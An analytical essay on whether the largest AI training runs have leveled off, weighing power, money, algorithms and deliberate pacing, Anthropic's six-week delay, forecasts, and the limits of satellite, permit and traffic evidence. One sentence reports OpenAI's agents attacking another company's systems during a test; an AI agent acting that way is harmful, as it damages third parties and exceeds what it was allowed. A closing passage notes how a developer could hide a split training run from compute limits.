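A model's training compute can be compared with what the largest site could do in three months at 40% utilization. Grok 4's training compute was 27% of that amount for New Carlisle, the largest site when the model came out in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra's was 14% for Colossus 2 as it stood in the summer of 2026. A share that kept falling would support the view that training clusters have leveled off. A share well above 200% would nearly prove that the run used linked sites, since even six months on the largest campus wouldn't provide that much compute.

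The drop from 27% to 14% isn't strong evidence of a peak yet. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The top seven all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so a larger run by Anthropic could easily be missing.

Cancellations are also hard to count. AIAIAI.FYI's short list covers only projects that local people or courts resisted, so it would omit a phase that a company quietly dropped for lack of money.

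Orders for links are more informative when the capacity is known. Reinforcement learning can run on tens of gigabits per second, while Epoch AI's plan for synchronous training required nearly 120 fiber pairs between neighboring sites. An order for a hundred pairs between two training campuses would therefore rank higher in the table. The absence of such an order proves little, because Core Automation trained a model over a 25 Gbps link.

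### Four causes that look alike

If the largest training run is smaller than the trend implies, the cause could be a shortage of power, a shortage of money, better algorithms or a decision to slow down. These causes affect construction and chip purchases differently, and outsiders can partly observe those effects.

If power is the limit, finished buildings stand empty while their owners keep buying chips for other sites. Hyperion fits this pattern. If money is the limit, owners stop work even where electricity is ready, and several companies cut chip purchases at once. In August, *Reports* (Vincent, 2026), a summary of research by three industry analysts, found that demand, construction and capital were all still accelerating while power, labor and communities held projects back. That pointed to power as the main limit. Technology shares fell afterward, so it would be harder to tell whether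 a project cancelled in 2027 lacked power or money.

If better algorithms cause a peak, companies will keep building and buying, but they will use the chips for other things, and their models will improve without larger runs. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss could help test this if the company added the compute used for each point. Falling loss at constant compute would show that better methods had replaced scale. Companies might still want scale, though, since Magic used its efficiency gain for a larger run.

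Deliberate slowing became a serious possibility in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for it in September because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier.

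Anthropic has already delayed a run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment. The start moved from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the trend in training compute, it is a small change:

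4.3^(6/52) ≈ 1.18

A six-week delay leaves the largest run at any given date about 15% smaller than it would have been, a difference too small to detect in the available estimates.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. Parekh notes that the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait restricts how companies use a finished model but doesn't limit how many chips they can train on. It might even favor larger runs if it slows progress in methods. In the simple model of run length, slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile, and a longer run on the same cluster uses more compute.

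A law could have a larger effect. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. Under such a rule, companies might hold back their largest training runs while their campuses continued to grow and serve users. From outside, this would look just like clusters leveling off for technical reasons.

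American AI legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that it could move once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The White House may resist. A new law would come too late to change which sites open in 2027, but it could affect training runs in 2028.

The best evidence of deliberate slowing would be a public commitment, followed by delays in starting clusters that were ready. Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access to verify such commitments. These evaluators could also distinguish a company that chose to wait from one that cited safety to explain a delay caused by a technical problem.

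### What forecasters expected

Published forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Forecast | Date | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Campuses of 1–5 GW are likely to be possible by 2030 |
| Vladimir Nesov | October 2025 | The largest training systems use about 2 GW in 2027–28, against 5 GW on trend |
| Epoch AI | November 2025 | The largest run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years |
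| Glenn Lockwood | May 2026 | Companies can't justify a generation of sites larger than the current one |
| Epoch AI | June 2026 | The site record returns to trend by early 2028 and grows no faster through 2028 |

Nesov, who writes online about AI scaling, estimated the facility power of the largest training system at 22 megawatts in 2022, 150 in 2024 and 900 in 2026. That is roughly a sixfold increase every two years, and the same growth would bring it to about 5 gigawatts in 2028. He expected only 2 gigawatts, because the spending that OpenAI and its partners had announced covered about 7 gigawatts over three years across all their sites, much of it for serving users.

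Site data so far fit his forecast better than the trend, but they are not conclusive. Fairwater Wisconsin should need 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts in May 2028, which is closer to his forecast of 2 gigawatts than to the trend's 5. But Colossus 2 already needs 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts, well above his figure for 2026. That would contradict his forecast only if a single training run used the whole site, which four companies share.

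He also argued that a company planning a very large training run should build one very large site, because that keeps every training method available. The lack of such sites would suggest that no company was planning such a run. OpenAI's Ohio lease has since weakened this argument, although the campus will still be small in 2028.

Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and they expect power shortages to push companies toward linked sites. Both they and Nesov could be right if two or three campuses of about two gigawatts train one model together. Their view conflicts with Lockwood's, since he doubts that developers need larger clusters.

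Epoch AI's forecast for November 2027 is the most demanding, because it requires either linked sites or a campus that grows faster than planned.

All these tests lag behind events. Nesov expected some models trained on 2026 hardware to come out only in 2027 or 2028, so a slowdown in cluster size after 2026 might not show in released models until 2028 or 2029.

### What satellites and permits cannot show

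Satellite images help analysts estimate how much hardware a site can run, but they don't show what the hardware is doing. Epoch AI now lists the AI developer Reflection as a fourth user of Colossus 2, and no image could show how the four users divide the chips.

Links between sites are even harder to observe, so two campuses that train one model together can look exactly like two that train separate models. A permit may show the route of a new cable, but not how many fibers the owner is using or whether they carry gradients, user traffic or copies of files. A company can also lease existing fiber, which requires no new trench.

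The record of sites is also incomplete. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks held about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute in July 2026. By September the share was about 44%. Construction alone can't explain that increase in two months, so much of it must come from researchers adding sites that already existed. Adding up the tracked sites would therefore be a misleading way to measure how fast total compute is growing.

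Network traffic could also reveal a distributed training run. Kryś and colleagues consider a developer that splits a run among several cloud providers to stay below a legal limit on compute. Each provider could see how much data its customer's machines send and to which addresses, but the providers would have to share that information to recognize a single run. Low-communication training makes the run harder to recognize. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the exchanges. If a company owns both its sites and the fiber between them, no outside provider sees the traffic.

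Electric utilities may be best placed to tell whether two campuses are training one model, because a grid operator could see their power use rise and fall together during a synchronous run. A run using Decoupled DiLoCo would not show this pattern.
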